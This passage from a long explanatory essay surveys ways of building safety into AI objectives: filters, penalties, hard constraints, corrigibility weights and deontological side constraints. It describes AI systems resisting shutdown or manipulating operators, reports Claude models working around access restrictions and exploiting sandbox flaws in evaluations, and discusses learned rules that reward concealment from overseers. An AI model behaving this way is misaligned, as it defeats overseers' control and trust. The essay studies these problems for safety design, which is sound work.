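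Yudkowsky lists several clauses that fail in this way. If the objective rewards the AI for having a button, the AI still does better when nobody presses it. If the objective also favours a press whenever the operators want one, the AI gains by changing what they want. A clause that makes it shut down after a press may lead it to build a second system beforehand to fetch the coffee anyway.

To direct the AI, its designers would have to make it prefer to keep the button, leave the decision to press it entirely to the operators, and shut down in an orderly way when they press it, without doing anything else. They could instead limit the AI so that it never considers the button, but this is also difficult because an accurate model of its surroundings will tend to include the button. Yudkowsky calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

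By this classification, a post-hoc filter that keeps blocking harmful plans is opposition, and Yudkowsky would not make it the main defence. The special clauses in the coffee robot's objective don't count as successful direction either, because the robot still gains from avoiding shutdown and each clause blocks only one way of doing so. A constraint can be a form of limiting if it keeps the search out of a whole domain, but if it only bans particular options, the search can still find close substitutes.

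### Workarounds in current models

Current language models also look for another way to do a task when something blocks the first. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers, including submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting round the limits of a tool. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

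These cases fit the assumption that the system searches for ways to reach a result. The restriction blocked one route but left the task in place, so other routes were still worth trying. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that models also exploited mistakes in the set-up of its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs tests, but did not compromise any system outside them.

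The cases don't show how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases also don't show that a restriction in the objective would have worked better, since most of the obstacles were ordinary access controls and tool limits.

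Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use workarounds the tools' designers had never seen. Switching off access avoids this problem because nobody has to list the harmful things a model might do online, but it also stops the evaluations from measuring anything that needs a live connection.

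### Listing what is allowed

Arbital recommends a less drastic version of the same idea, in which designers list approved kinds of strategy and exclude everything else. An option that nobody has thought of is then off-limits by default. The canal bridge missing from the lorry's list of weak bridges would also be missing from a list of bridges that an engineer had inspected and approved, so it would fail the check.

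An allow-list has drawbacks. The lorry would have to avoid every safe bridge that engineers had not yet inspected, and a system limited to familiar strategies will rarely find a better one. The entries also have to be narrow. "Send the customer an email" covers both a delivery notice and a fraudulent invoice. If the designers approve such broad categories, the search can find the harmful options within them, just as it found the gaps in a list of bans.

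An allow-list can work as a filter, a constraint or a penalty, so recommending one doesn't determine where to apply the safety requirement. The rest of the argument doesn't either, because it supports better coverage. Yudkowsky's definition describes a penalty that misses the close substitute X′, but a filter or a constraint with the same gap would miss it too.

Yudkowsky describes an objective that would avoid the problem. If the system had a concept of "low-value" that included everything people would consider low in value, designers could replace all the patches with one instruction to do X but not low-value X. A filter that used the same concept would also catch every bad substitute.

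### Learning the point of a ban

Designers might get closer to such a concept by having the system learn what their bans have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its designer bans breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one and a red one. A child in the same position would soon understand that the rule covers all vases, and probably anything fragile. The robot could likewise treat each ban as an example and infer the general rule. It has to generalise somewhat anyway, since even a ban on breaking white vases is useless unless the robot can recognise a white vase from any angle and in any light.

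Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a few labelled examples won't teach a system the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules, because that boundary is extremely complicated even though "poisonous" is a single word. What people value is more complicated still, so he expects a set of examples to leave out cases that the system will reach as its options grow.

This objection is strongest against a system that has to learn every concept from the bans themselves. A language model has already been trained on an enormous range of human writing that uses words such as "poisonous" and "fragile", so a few examples may be enough to indicate which familiar concept the designer means. This reply works well for vases, and probably for most everyday instructions. It works less well under heavy optimisation, because a large search can find the rare cases where a learned concept is wrong, as Wachi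 and colleagues showed with learned safety models.

A set of bans can also fit more than one general rule. The programmers of the happiness maximiser might hope it will learn not to make people happy in ways they would reject on reflection. But their bans fit the rules "don't get people to take drugs" and "don't do anything the programmers will notice and penalise" just as well. The first rule allows the final plan to alter people's brains. The second rewards concealment, and it may be the easiest of the three to learn because it describes exactly how the programmers chose what to ban.

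More bans on drugs won't help the programmers distinguish between these rules. They need examples in which the rules give different results, such as a harmful plan that doesn't involve drugs and that they would normally miss. They can't label a plan they never see, so they would have to stage some cases in which the AI appears to be unobserved, and make those cases look real. Ofria's first test failed because its inputs never changed, and the organisms evolved to behave differently whenever those inputs appeared.

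## The case for an objective that ranks every unsafe state below a safe one

An optimiser banned from particular actions can still cause the same harm in another way. A designer can instead penalise the harm itself. If the objective ranks every unsafe state below a safe one that the system could reach, a perfect optimiser never chooses a path to an unsafe state.

People who favour this approach argue that it stops the search from working against the safety measure. A routing program with a filter still ranks the route over the weak bridge first, so it will choose that route if the filter misses it. If the program scores a bridge collapse as worse than any number of late deliveries, a route that would collapse the bridge ranks below every safe route, even if the filter misses it. A more powerful search then makes the program better at avoiding collapses.

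The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that a significant number of methods put ethics into the reward or objective, often as a second reward or a penalty for misconduct. It recommends that researchers accept that such methods are useful and concentrate on how to represent ethics in them.

For a single choice, the penalty only has to exceed the unsafe option's lead, which was 10 points for the lorry. The necessary penalty is harder to calculate for a series of choices, because the harm may come long after the action that made it inevitable.

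### How large the penalty must be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) work out a penalty that is always large enough under certain assumptions. In one of their examples, a car is approaching a pedestrian. The engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a collision, but doesn't have to list the states they call irrecoverable, where a collision is already unavoidable because, for example, the car is going too fast to stop in time. They assume that nothing happens by chance and that an irrecoverable state leads to a listed one within H steps, whatever the agent does. They also change the task so that an agent that enters a listed state stays there forever and loses C points at every step.

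Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards the agent can get in one step, and γ the discount factor. At best, an action that makes a collision unavoidable earns r_max for H steps and −C at every step after that. Its total is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe forever. Even if it then earned the lowest reward at every step, its total would be r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if this worst case beats the unsafe action's best case, which happens when

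C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C must exceed these values:

| Steps before the harm (H) | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | about 37,600 |
| 500 | 151 | more than 10²² |

A penalty of 0.11 per step can deter an agent that earns up to 1 point per step, because the penalty never ends. With γ at 0.99, ten steps at the top reward add up to about 9.6 points. An endless penalty of C per step that starts ten steps from now adds up to about 90C, so C must exceed 9.6/90, or about 0.107.

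The longer the harm is delayed, the larger the penalty must be to deter the agent, because the agent has more time to collect rewards first and discounting shrinks the penalty. If the harm is 500 steps away, the agent can first collect rewards worth about 99 points, while the endless penalty is worth only about 0.66C.

The penalty applies to the state, so a new way of causing a collision incurs the same penalty as a known one. Designers may also find it easier to list harmful outcomes than harmful actions. For example, a penalty for "a bridge collapses under the lorry" covers a canal bridge even if the designers left it off their list of weak bridges.

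But the reward still has to detect the unsafe state. If the training simulator treats the canal bridge as sound, the bridge never collapses in training, and the program learns to use it. If the engineer leaves a harmful state off the list, the nearest unblocked strategy may lead to that state.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) contains a related result for control systems: any large enough penalty makes the best controllers both safe and as good at the task as safety allows. The result depends on the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can remain safe. A perfect controller never leaves this set if the states outside it are less attractive than those inside. Engineers rarely know the set accurately, so this condition is hard to check directly.

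### Agents that are still learning

The bound on C applies to an agent that already knows the value of every action. An agent that is still learning may crash because it doesn't yet know what causes crashes. Thomas and colleagues try to prevent this by having the agent learn a model of its surroundings and use it to predict the next few steps.

They prove that this can be safe if the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the real one. The agent plans for the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, the agent's highest-ranked action is safe. Far from anything the agent has experienced, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this value, and the guarantee no longer applies.

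The version they tested averages the predictions of several models instead of assuming the worst, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. It therefore lacks the guarantee. They trained it on four simulated robots that earned rewards for moving forwards. A violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The agent simulated ten steps ahead, with γ at 0.99. Over five runs per method, it earned at least as much reward as several safe-learning methods without such models, with a fraction of their violations.

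When Thomas and colleagues increased the penalty C, violations fell substantially but the robots took longer to learn to earn rewards. A learning system has to estimate which actions are dangerous, so a huge penalty can also steer it away from useful actions that are close to dangerous ones. The lorry program didn't have this problem because it had the exact score of all five plans.

### The smallest penalty that works

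A designer would like the smallest penalty that still makes the best policy safe, because a larger one could slow learning unnecessarily. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) call this the Minmax penalty. They study undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every state.

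They illustrate the problem with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s₀ and must reach the goal s₃ without entering the unsafe state s₁, and every move earns a reward of −1. One action takes it directly from s₀ to s₁, and the other takes it to s₃ through s₂. If entering s₁ earns only the usual −1, the agent does best by going there, because that ends the task after one move instead of two. Reaching the goal earns a higher total reward only if the reward for entering s₁ is below −2.

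The 2023 paper calculates the penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the largest number of steps that the task can be expected to last, over all policies and starting states. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends safely. To calculate it, take any two policies and find the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. The smallest such difference over all pairs of policies is the controllability. It is 1 if nothing happens by chance and falls towards zero as chance takes over. Writing it as K, and the lowest and highest rewards as R_min and R_max, the formula is

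Minmax penalty = the lower of R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D/K.

In the deterministic chain, R_min is −1, R_max is 0, D is 2 and K is 1, so the penalty is −2, which is the correct value.

Now suppose that an action in s₀ has the other action's effect one time in four, and that the move from s₂ to s₃ fails one time in four, so that the agent must try again. K falls to 0.5 and D is still 2, so the formula gives −4. But comparing the two policies' expected totals shows that any reward below about −2.3 is enough. The formula is safe here but stricter than necessary, although the 2023 paper describes it as exact. In a later poster, also called *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) use D and K only to set bounds on the Minmax penalty. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every environment.

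In practice, their agent estimates the penalty as it learns. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and the difference between them is the penalty it receives whenever it enters an unsafe state. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule, which works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The agent still needs to be told which states are unsafe.

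The 2023 experiments began with a small grid in which an agent had to walk round a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and random actions replaced a quarter of its own. Each of 70 runs lasted 10,000 attempts. When the researchers fixed the penalty for stepping into lava at values from 0 to 5 points, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The agent's own estimate of the penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. This estimate grew as the researchers made the environment more random, but failures also became more common because the agent started next to the lava.

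The harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among several hazards. A collision ended the attempt and gave a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm, the same algorithm with the estimated penalty, and two algorithms designed to keep safety costs below a limit, here set to zero. Over ten runs each, the estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. The other three algorithms earned more reward but took risky routes and often collided. The two versions of the standard algorithm differed only in the penalty, so their results suggest that −1 was too small to make the robot avoid collisions.

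In a third test, with one large hazard and five runs, random interference with the robot's actions had little effect on how often it failed.

### When some risk always remains

These results count a policy as safe if it makes the risk as low as possible, no matter how poorly it performs the task. This matters little if the agent can eliminate the risk. If it can't, a very large penalty may make it give up nearly all its task performance for a tiny reduction in risk.

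Suppose the ring road scores 90 and halting at the depot scores 20, with fatal accident risks of 10 in a million and 1 in a million respectively. If a fatal accident carries a penalty of a million points, the program chooses the ring road. If the penalty is above about 7.8 million, it keeps the lorry at the depot, giving up 70 points to avoid nine fatal accidents per million trips. The Minmax formula is designed to produce the second result. It divides by controllability, so the penalty becomes enormous when policies differ only slightly in risk.

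Some designers would accept that trade to avoid a fatal accident, but few would accept it to avoid a scratched bumper. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse and that their method treats all unsafe states as equally bad. They suggest scaling down the penalty for less harmful states, which would let the agent pass closer to them.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch another way to deal with chance. The designer chooses an acceptable risk, p, and the penalty only has to deter actions that carry a risk of at least p even if the agent does everything right afterwards. If each such action has a probability of at least q of leading to an unsafe state within H steps, their derivation requires qγ^H to be greater than p.

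For example, let p be 1% and q be 50%, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99. If H is 10, the agent will avoid the dangerous actions if C is above about 1.24, compared with 0.11 if outcomes were deterministic. If H is 500, qγ^H is only about 0.3%, which is below p, so no value of C satisfies the condition. The method also needs a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks. If the mildest dangerous action carries a risk only just above p, q can't be much larger than p, and discounting brings qγ^H below p.

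### Calculating the weight of an ethical objective

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, apply the same idea to ethical behaviour. Their method, ethical embedding, starts with two separate rewards. The individual reward measures success at the agent's own task. The ethical reward takes away a point for breaking a norm and adds up to a point for a praiseworthy action. The method then finds the smallest weight w for which every policy that maximises

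individual reward + w × ethical reward

is fully ethical and does as well at its own task as any ethical policy can.

In their example, two agents are on their way to work, and litter blocks one agent's path. It can throw the litter aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin. It earns 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step on the way. After discounting, three policies matter:

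| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Total, w = 5 | Total, w = 7.1 | Total, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter, whoever is there | 4.67 | −0.50 | 2.17 | 1.12 | −5.33 |
| Only avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 2.03 | 2.28 | 3.83 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.29 | 5.39 |

Using the bin gives the agent 0.84 fewer points of individual value than the middle policy, but 0.12 more points of ethical value. It therefore scores higher overall when w, the weight on ethical value, is above 0.84/0.12 = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 7.1 and trained an agent with a standard algorithm for 5,000 rounds. The agent settled on using the bin within the first 1,500 rounds.

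With that weight, using the bin leads by only about 0.01 points. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that the guarantee begins only once the agent's policy is close enough to the best one. With a lead this small, an agent that slightly misjudged the values could settle for the middle policy. At w = 20 the lead is about 1.6 points. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight because they want to change the agent's original task as little as possible, but a designer more worried about half-trained agents would choose a larger one.

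The three policies form a convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that fixed weights can only produce policies on the hull, so they cannot produce some compromises between the two rewards. In a finite environment, the most ethical policy is always on the hull, so ethical embedding can find a suitable weight.

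The guarantee holds only if a fully ethical policy exists, so it doesn't apply when every available action breaks some norm. The designer must also write the norms and decide what deserves praise, so the coverage problem remains.

Finding the hull can take a lot of computation. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) say that an exact version for several agents works only on small problems, and they propose an extension that uses neural networks. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the method to several values ranked in order of importance. Their demonstration uses safety, comfort and achievement (which represents the agent's own task), and the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer ranks them.

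### Putting safety first in a strict order

A lexicographic objective compares options on the most important measure first and uses the next measure only to break ties. If safety comes first, no amount of task reward can make up for any loss of safety, and the designer doesn't have to calculate a penalty.

Exact ties are rare when safety is a probability. If one route has a risk of 10.0 in a million and another 10.1, a strict order ranks the first higher regardless of the deliveries. A designer can avoid this with a coarser measure, for instance by treating all risks below some level as equal.

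*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the idea to corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. The assistant in Nayebi's model has five scores, in order of priority: whether it waits for a person's approval before acting, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth, and avoids actions that close off future options, and then how well it does its task.

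Nayebi calls this objective lexicographic, but it is actually a weighted sum with large enough gaps between the weights. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, from the highest priority to the lowest. Let B be the largest size of the task score, positive or negative, and c the smallest penalty that the impact score can give. As well as falling in order, the weights must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, and

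α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. An assistant that waits for approval then scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it does as badly as possible on everything else. One that acts without approval scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11. The worst score for the safe choice is therefore higher than the best score for the unsafe one, as in Thomas and colleagues' proof.

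The best policy in a single round is therefore to ask first, tell the truth and have as little impact as possible. This avoids some of the paralysis that a strict order can cause, because the task goes ahead if the person agrees. But the assistant has to ask before every action, and Nayebi shows that it can satisfy the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm if the person agrees to everything. To guarantee an overall benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person stops any action they expect to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average.

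Nayebi also allows for errors in the scores and in the assistant's planning. The probability of a failure is at most a constant times the total error, and the constant is smaller when the weights leave wider margins. Bigger safety weights widen the margins, but they also magnify errors in the safety scores. If c is 0.1 and each of the five scores could be wrong by 0.01 in the same direction, the bound on the probability of failure is above 1 whatever the weights, so it guarantees nothing, though the assistant may still behave well.

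The guarantee is harder to extend to many rounds. In Thomas and colleagues' model, an agent that enters an unsafe state receives the penalty forever and earns no more rewards. Nayebi's assistant can break a rule, take the penalty for that round and then go on collecting rewards, so the proof has to allow for everything it might gain later. According to Nayebi's appendix, raising the top weight can't satisfy the proof's conditions if γ is 0.5 or more. The limit for the impact score is stricter. With c at 0.1, raising its weight works only if γ is below about 0.05, so that a reward in the next round counts for less than a twentieth of one now. Thomas and colleagues' robots used a γ of 0.99. When γ is higher, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (capping their size).

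Nayebi argues that separate scores are necessary because no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment. In the proof, an agent can replace all its future rewards with a constant higher than any genuine reward, and it always does so. But the weighted sum is also a single reward in each round, so an assistant that maximised it would do the same if it could. The five scores help by counting obedience, honesty and impact, which an ordinary task reward leaves out.

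Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the usual machine-learning one of training the scores on enough varied data to work in new situations. If the truthfulness score doesn't detect a new kind of lie, giving it a larger weight won't help, because the assistant still gets the maximum score when it tells that lie.

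## The case for a hard constraint instead of a penalty

A penalty puts safety and task performance on one scale, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty unless the designer has set its size correctly. Some engineers and moral philosophers think certain requirements should instead limit which options the optimiser can choose, however large the reward for breaking them.

Ramirez and colleagues object on engineering grounds to fixed penalties, whose weight doesn't change during training. They argue that the penalised problem can have a different solution from the constrained one, that finding a workable weight can take many training runs, and that a weight lets the system trade away a requirement. They apply these objections only to non-negotiable requirements, such as the memory limit a program must meet to run on a phone.

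### A problem that no fixed penalty solves

Their main example is to find the number x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57) that minimises cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. As x rises, cos(x) falls from 1 to 0 and sin(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, arcsin(ε). If ε is 0.5, x is π/6, or about 0.52, and cos(x) is about 0.87.

With a fixed penalty, the optimiser minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x). This sum is concave in x, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the optimiser chooses π/2 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it chooses 0, which meets the limit but has the highest cost. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No value of c makes it choose arcsin(ε).

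| x | cos(x) | sin(x) | Total, c = 0.5 | Total, c = 0.58 | Total, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 (correct for ε = 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.87 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 2 |

The standard theory of constrained optimisation gives the middle penalty, 0.58, for this problem. With this penalty, the arch is level at π/6, the correct answer, but that point is the top of the arch, so it gets the worst total. The fixed weights in ethical embedding have the same limitation.

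The example depends on penalising all of sin(x), including the part below the limit. If the penalty applies only to the excess, the optimiser minimises cos(x) + c·max(0, sin(x) − ε). With ε at 0.5, any c above about 1.73 gives x = π/6. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. Thomas and colleagues' penalty for entering an unsafe state is of this kind, because an agent that stays safe never incurs it.

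### Finding the right penalty during training

A fixed penalty can work if the problem is convex, which roughly means that the cost and the limited quantity are both bowl-shaped or straight when plotted. For example, minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1. With a penalty of c·x instead of the constraint, the optimiser returns x = 2 − c/2, so c = 2 gives the right answer. But c = 1 gives 1.5, which breaks the limit, and c = 3 gives 0.5, which sacrifices more performance than necessary. The designer usually can't know that c should be 2 without solving the constrained problem first.

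A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty weight that changes during training. It usually starts at zero. After each step, the program updates it by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + η(g(x) − ε)),

where η sets how fast it changes. The weight rises while the system is over the limit and falls while there is room to spare. In the convex example, suppose η is 1 and the optimiser finds the best x for each weight. With λ at 0 it chooses x = 2, which is 1 over the limit, so λ rises to 1. It then chooses 1.5, λ rises to 1.5, and the next choice is 1.25. The excess halves each time, and λ approaches 2 without anyone having calculated it. If λ never stops growing, the limit may be impossible to meet.

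This simple rule fails on the cosine problem, where x either swings back and forth or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues fixed this by damping the updates, so that λ also responds to changes in the excess. The damped version found arcsin(ε) for all eight values of ε they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

### What tuning costs

To measure how much work it takes to tune a fixed penalty, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active, give or take one percentage point. A penalty of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a penalty of 1 left 25.3%. They needed five more runs with values in between to reach 50.5%. Earlier work had met the same limit in one run with a multiplier. Leaving too few connections active did little harm in this test, since every network got more than 99.9% of its training examples right.

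Using a fixed penalty did more harm in Ramirez and colleagues' second test, which used 400 data points in two equal classes. The classifier had to give the first class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalties and as values of η, which sets how fast the multiplier changes. No fixed penalty came within a percentage point of the target. A penalty of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next highest, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 values of η reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. The multiplier settled at about 1.83, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable penalty. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the running time in this test and under 2% in the first.

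Their third objection is about accountability. If a company promises that its loan model will have no fairness gap between two groups, anyone with the data can check. If its engineers only add a weighted penalty for the gap, they can lower the weight and call it routine tuning. People with the data can still measure the gap, but they have no stated limit to compare it with.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss arguments for penalties. A penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, where a limit would draw an artificial line between acceptable and unacceptable. Fixed penalties are also simple to use and often good enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping it adds more settings to tune. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data. They reply that fixed penalties don't avoid this last problem either. That is true, but a "hard"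 constraint on a trained model is still reliable only to the extent that the model meets it on new data.

### Why the best policy may be random

Constraints work differently when the system makes a series of decisions. Researchers usually model such decisions as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process tracks at least one running total besides reward, such as damage or noise. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected value of each extra total within a limit.

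Suppose a lorry makes a delivery every night. Taking the high street scores 100 but wakes ten residents, while taking the ring road scores 90 and wakes nobody. The council allows an average of four woken residents a night. If the lorry must always use the same road, only the ring road is allowed. But if it takes the high street with a probability of 40% each night, on average it wakes four residents and scores 94, the best score possible within the limit.

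No penalty per resident woken makes the program choose that policy. If the penalty is below 1 point, the high street scores more, and if it is above 1 point, the ring road does. At exactly 1 point both roads score 90, so the right mixture ties with every other mixture and with taking the high street every night.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same average result, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. A training method therefore has to keep adjusting the multiplier instead of finding its final value and then optimising against it. In Szepesvári's small simulation, this worked when the multiplier changed quickly and the policy slowly. When the speeds were reversed, the policy kept swinging between extremes.

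The best action can also depend on how often the agent starts somewhere else. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent on the left can move right, which gains a point of reward but uses up a point of its safety allowance. An agent that starts on the right adds a point to the allowance. If the agent always starts on the left, it should never move. If it starts there three times in four, it should move on a third of those starts. The best action differs, even though the agent's situation on the left is the same, because the limit applies to the average over all starts.

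Little randomness is needed. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages in a broad class of finite problems, an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), an agent with continuous states and actions may not need to randomise at all. Szepesvári notes that randomness is hard to defend in products such as self-driving cars, where people want to know why the system acted as it did. But finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard in general, while the best randomised policy is comparatively easy to compute.

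### Can one reward express any goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The lorry's limit seems to be a counterexample. Bowling, Martin and colleagues prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that, if the reward may depend only on the latest step, the hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that satisfy five axioms.

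One axiom, independence, requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. Preferences under the council's limit violate this axiom. Taking the ring road every night is better than taking the high street every night, because the limit forbids the latter. Now change each policy so that the lorry takes the ring road 60% of the time and its original road the other 40%. The first policy still scores 90, but the second is now within the limit and scores 94, so it becomes the better one. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that constrained problems can also violate a second axiom, continuity.

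They conclude that such problems don't always fit their definition of a goal. Supporters of the hypothesis can therefore say that a limit on an average is not a rational goal, while critics can say that the axioms are too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leans towards the critics, pointing out that writing a goal as a single reward forces it to obey all five axioms, whether or not that is appropriate.

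A penalty can still work for a requirement that the agent must never break. If the council allowed no woken residents, any penalty above 1 point would produce the correct policy. The single reward fails for limits that allow some harm but less than the agent would otherwise cause.

A limit on expected damage can still allow a disaster. A routing program limited to £100 of expected damage per trip could do £100 of damage to a bollard every time, or run a one-in-100,000 risk of destroying a £10 million bridge. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs out of fuel even though its policy respects the limit on average. Designers can instead cap the probability of exceeding the limit, or require the agent to stay within it on every trip or at every moment. They can also set the limit at zero, as engineers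 often do with safety filters.

### Side constraints

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights are side constraints on what a person may do, not goals to promote. Suppose a gang will murder five innocent people unless Anna murders one. If her goal is to minimise violations of rights, she should do it, because one murder is fewer than five. If rights are side constraints, she must not, even though more people will die.

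An AI with an enormous penalty for every murder, whoever commits it, would kill one person to prevent five murders. Penalising only the AI's own murders removes that incentive, but the AI might still kill one person today if it expected that this would stop it from killing five people next week. A side constraint applies to each act when the AI chooses it, so preventing future violations can't justify a present one.

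Some philosophers reply that this distinction is only a matter of wording. In 1993, James Dreier described a general method for restating a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes, by counting whatever the theory objects to in an action as a bad part of the outcome. An absolute ban on breaking promises becomes a ranking in which a broken promise outweighs everything else. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) gives the version for lying, in which each person assigns infinite negative value to their own lies.

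The word "own" is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his. A ranking that ignores who is acting puts one broken promise above two. Philosophers such as Douglas Portmore therefore use rankings that depend on who is acting. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so his ranking puts breaking one of them below two promises broken by others.

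Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that some theories still can't be restated, even on a generous definition. One kind gives different people different aims, as side constraints do. Brown allows that a ranking could vary from person to person, but argues that there would then be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. A second kind allows moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A complete ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one top option, so it can't reproduce that verdict.

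The third kind allows an option to be wrong in one situation and right in another, even though the same better option is available in both. Suppose a theory permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options score 120, 100 and 80, the minimum is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If a 60 replaces the 120, the minimum falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking can produce both results if the right options are always the highest-ranked ones available.

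The first of these limits matters least to an AI designer, who needs a ranking for one system and doesn't have to show that everyone shares it. The second is a practical problem, because a machine with no permitted option will still do something, even if it only stops. Anthropic avoids this problem by choosing prohibitions that Claude can always satisfy by refusing to act.

### Absolute rules and small risks

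The restatements above assume that the agent knows what each act will bring about. Under uncertainty, an absolute rule against killing is hard to apply. It rules out even driving to the shops if it forbids any risk of killing, and it almost never applies if it forbids only acts that are certain to kill. The obvious compromise is to forbid an act when its probability of killing someone is above some threshold.

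Jackson and Smith challenge this compromise in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, perhaps deliberately and perhaps not. Shooting the skier is the only way to save them. Suppose the rule permits shooting if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and there are two such skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting each skier considered separately, but it seems to forbid shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

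In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the rule protects individual people, not groups. They argue that the combined risk is irrelevant because neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly shot. This may be right about what each skier can demand, but it would not reassure a company whose AI makes a million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million risk of killing a different person. The company would still face about a 63% chance of at least one death.

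### Barrington's absolutist AI

In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington argues that AI systems should have absolute constraints for safety reasons, so his case doesn't depend on whether absolutism is the correct moral theory.

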